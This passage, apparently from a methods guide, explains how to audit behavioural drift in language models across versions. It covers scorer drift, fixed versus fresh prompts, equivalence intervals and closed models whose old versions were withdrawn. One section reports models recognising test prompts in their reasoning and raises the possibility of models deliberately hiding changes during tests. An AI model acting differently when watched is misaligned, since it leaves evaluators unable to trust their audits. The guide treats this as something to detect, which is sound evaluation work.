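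A scorer that runs on someone else's service can drift like any other model. The team can avoid this problem by using a saved open-weight model as the scorer. Alternatively, it can keep every reply, as Kaplan recommends, and have one scorer rate the old and new replies together in mixed order. Rescoring the same stored replies at each audit measures the scorer's drift directly. Liu cites a 2026 method based on fixed anchors that correctly traced drift to the model or the scorer in all 240 trials.

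A fixed set of prompts allows paired comparisons over time, but it becomes less representative as users find new uses for the model, and developers may tune the model to those prompts. The team should also run the old and new versions on fresh prompts from current use. Suppose refusals in live traffic have risen from 5% to 8%. If both versions refuse 5% of the fixed prompts and 8% of the fresh ones, the users' requests have changed and the model probably has not.

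Fresh prompts from real users are also harder to recognise as tests. The two judge models in Kaplan's study gave his questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for resembling a test. His unmodified model and the versions fine-tuned on medical data mentioned being tested in their written reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions. The rate was 34% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and 75% when the prompt contained 100 harmful medical exchanges.

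Recognition did not seem to affect Kaplan's results. The condition with the 75% rate produced no drift, and the questions that looked most like tests drifted as much as the others. But he did not study models that deliberately hide changes during tests. If an update changes behaviour on fresh prompts but not on similar fixed ones, the team should check whether the new version recognises the fixed set.

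### After the old version has been withdrawn

A concurrent control is impossible once the provider has withdrawn the old version. AI as Normal Technology's article on GPT-4 noted that OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months. A team using an open model can avoid this problem by saving the weights and the serving software.

For a closed model, the team can still use stored replies to rule out changes in the scorer and a fixed set of prompts to rule out changes in users' requests. These methods can't separate changes in the weights, serving and the provider's hidden settings. Another model that the provider has left unchanged can serve as a rough control for the servers, but a fault may affect it differently.

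Past reruns of the old version can show how large such shifts usually are. Suppose the differences between sessions had a standard deviation of 1.5 points beyond sampling error. A comparison with a sampling error of 0.85 points then has a total standard error of √(0.85² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.7 points, and its 90% interval extends 2.8 points either side. The team cannot establish equivalence within 2 points, but it can within 5 if the observed difference is below about 2.2. This assumes that the latest shift is no more unusual than the earlier ones.

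The team can also drop the comparison and test the new version against a fixed requirement, such as refusing at least 88% of harmful requests. If the new version refuses 900 of 1,000 independent prompts, the lower end of the 90% interval is 88.4%, so the version meets the requirement on the day of the test. The result doesn't show whether the model has drifted, but it may be enough to decide whether to keep using the service.
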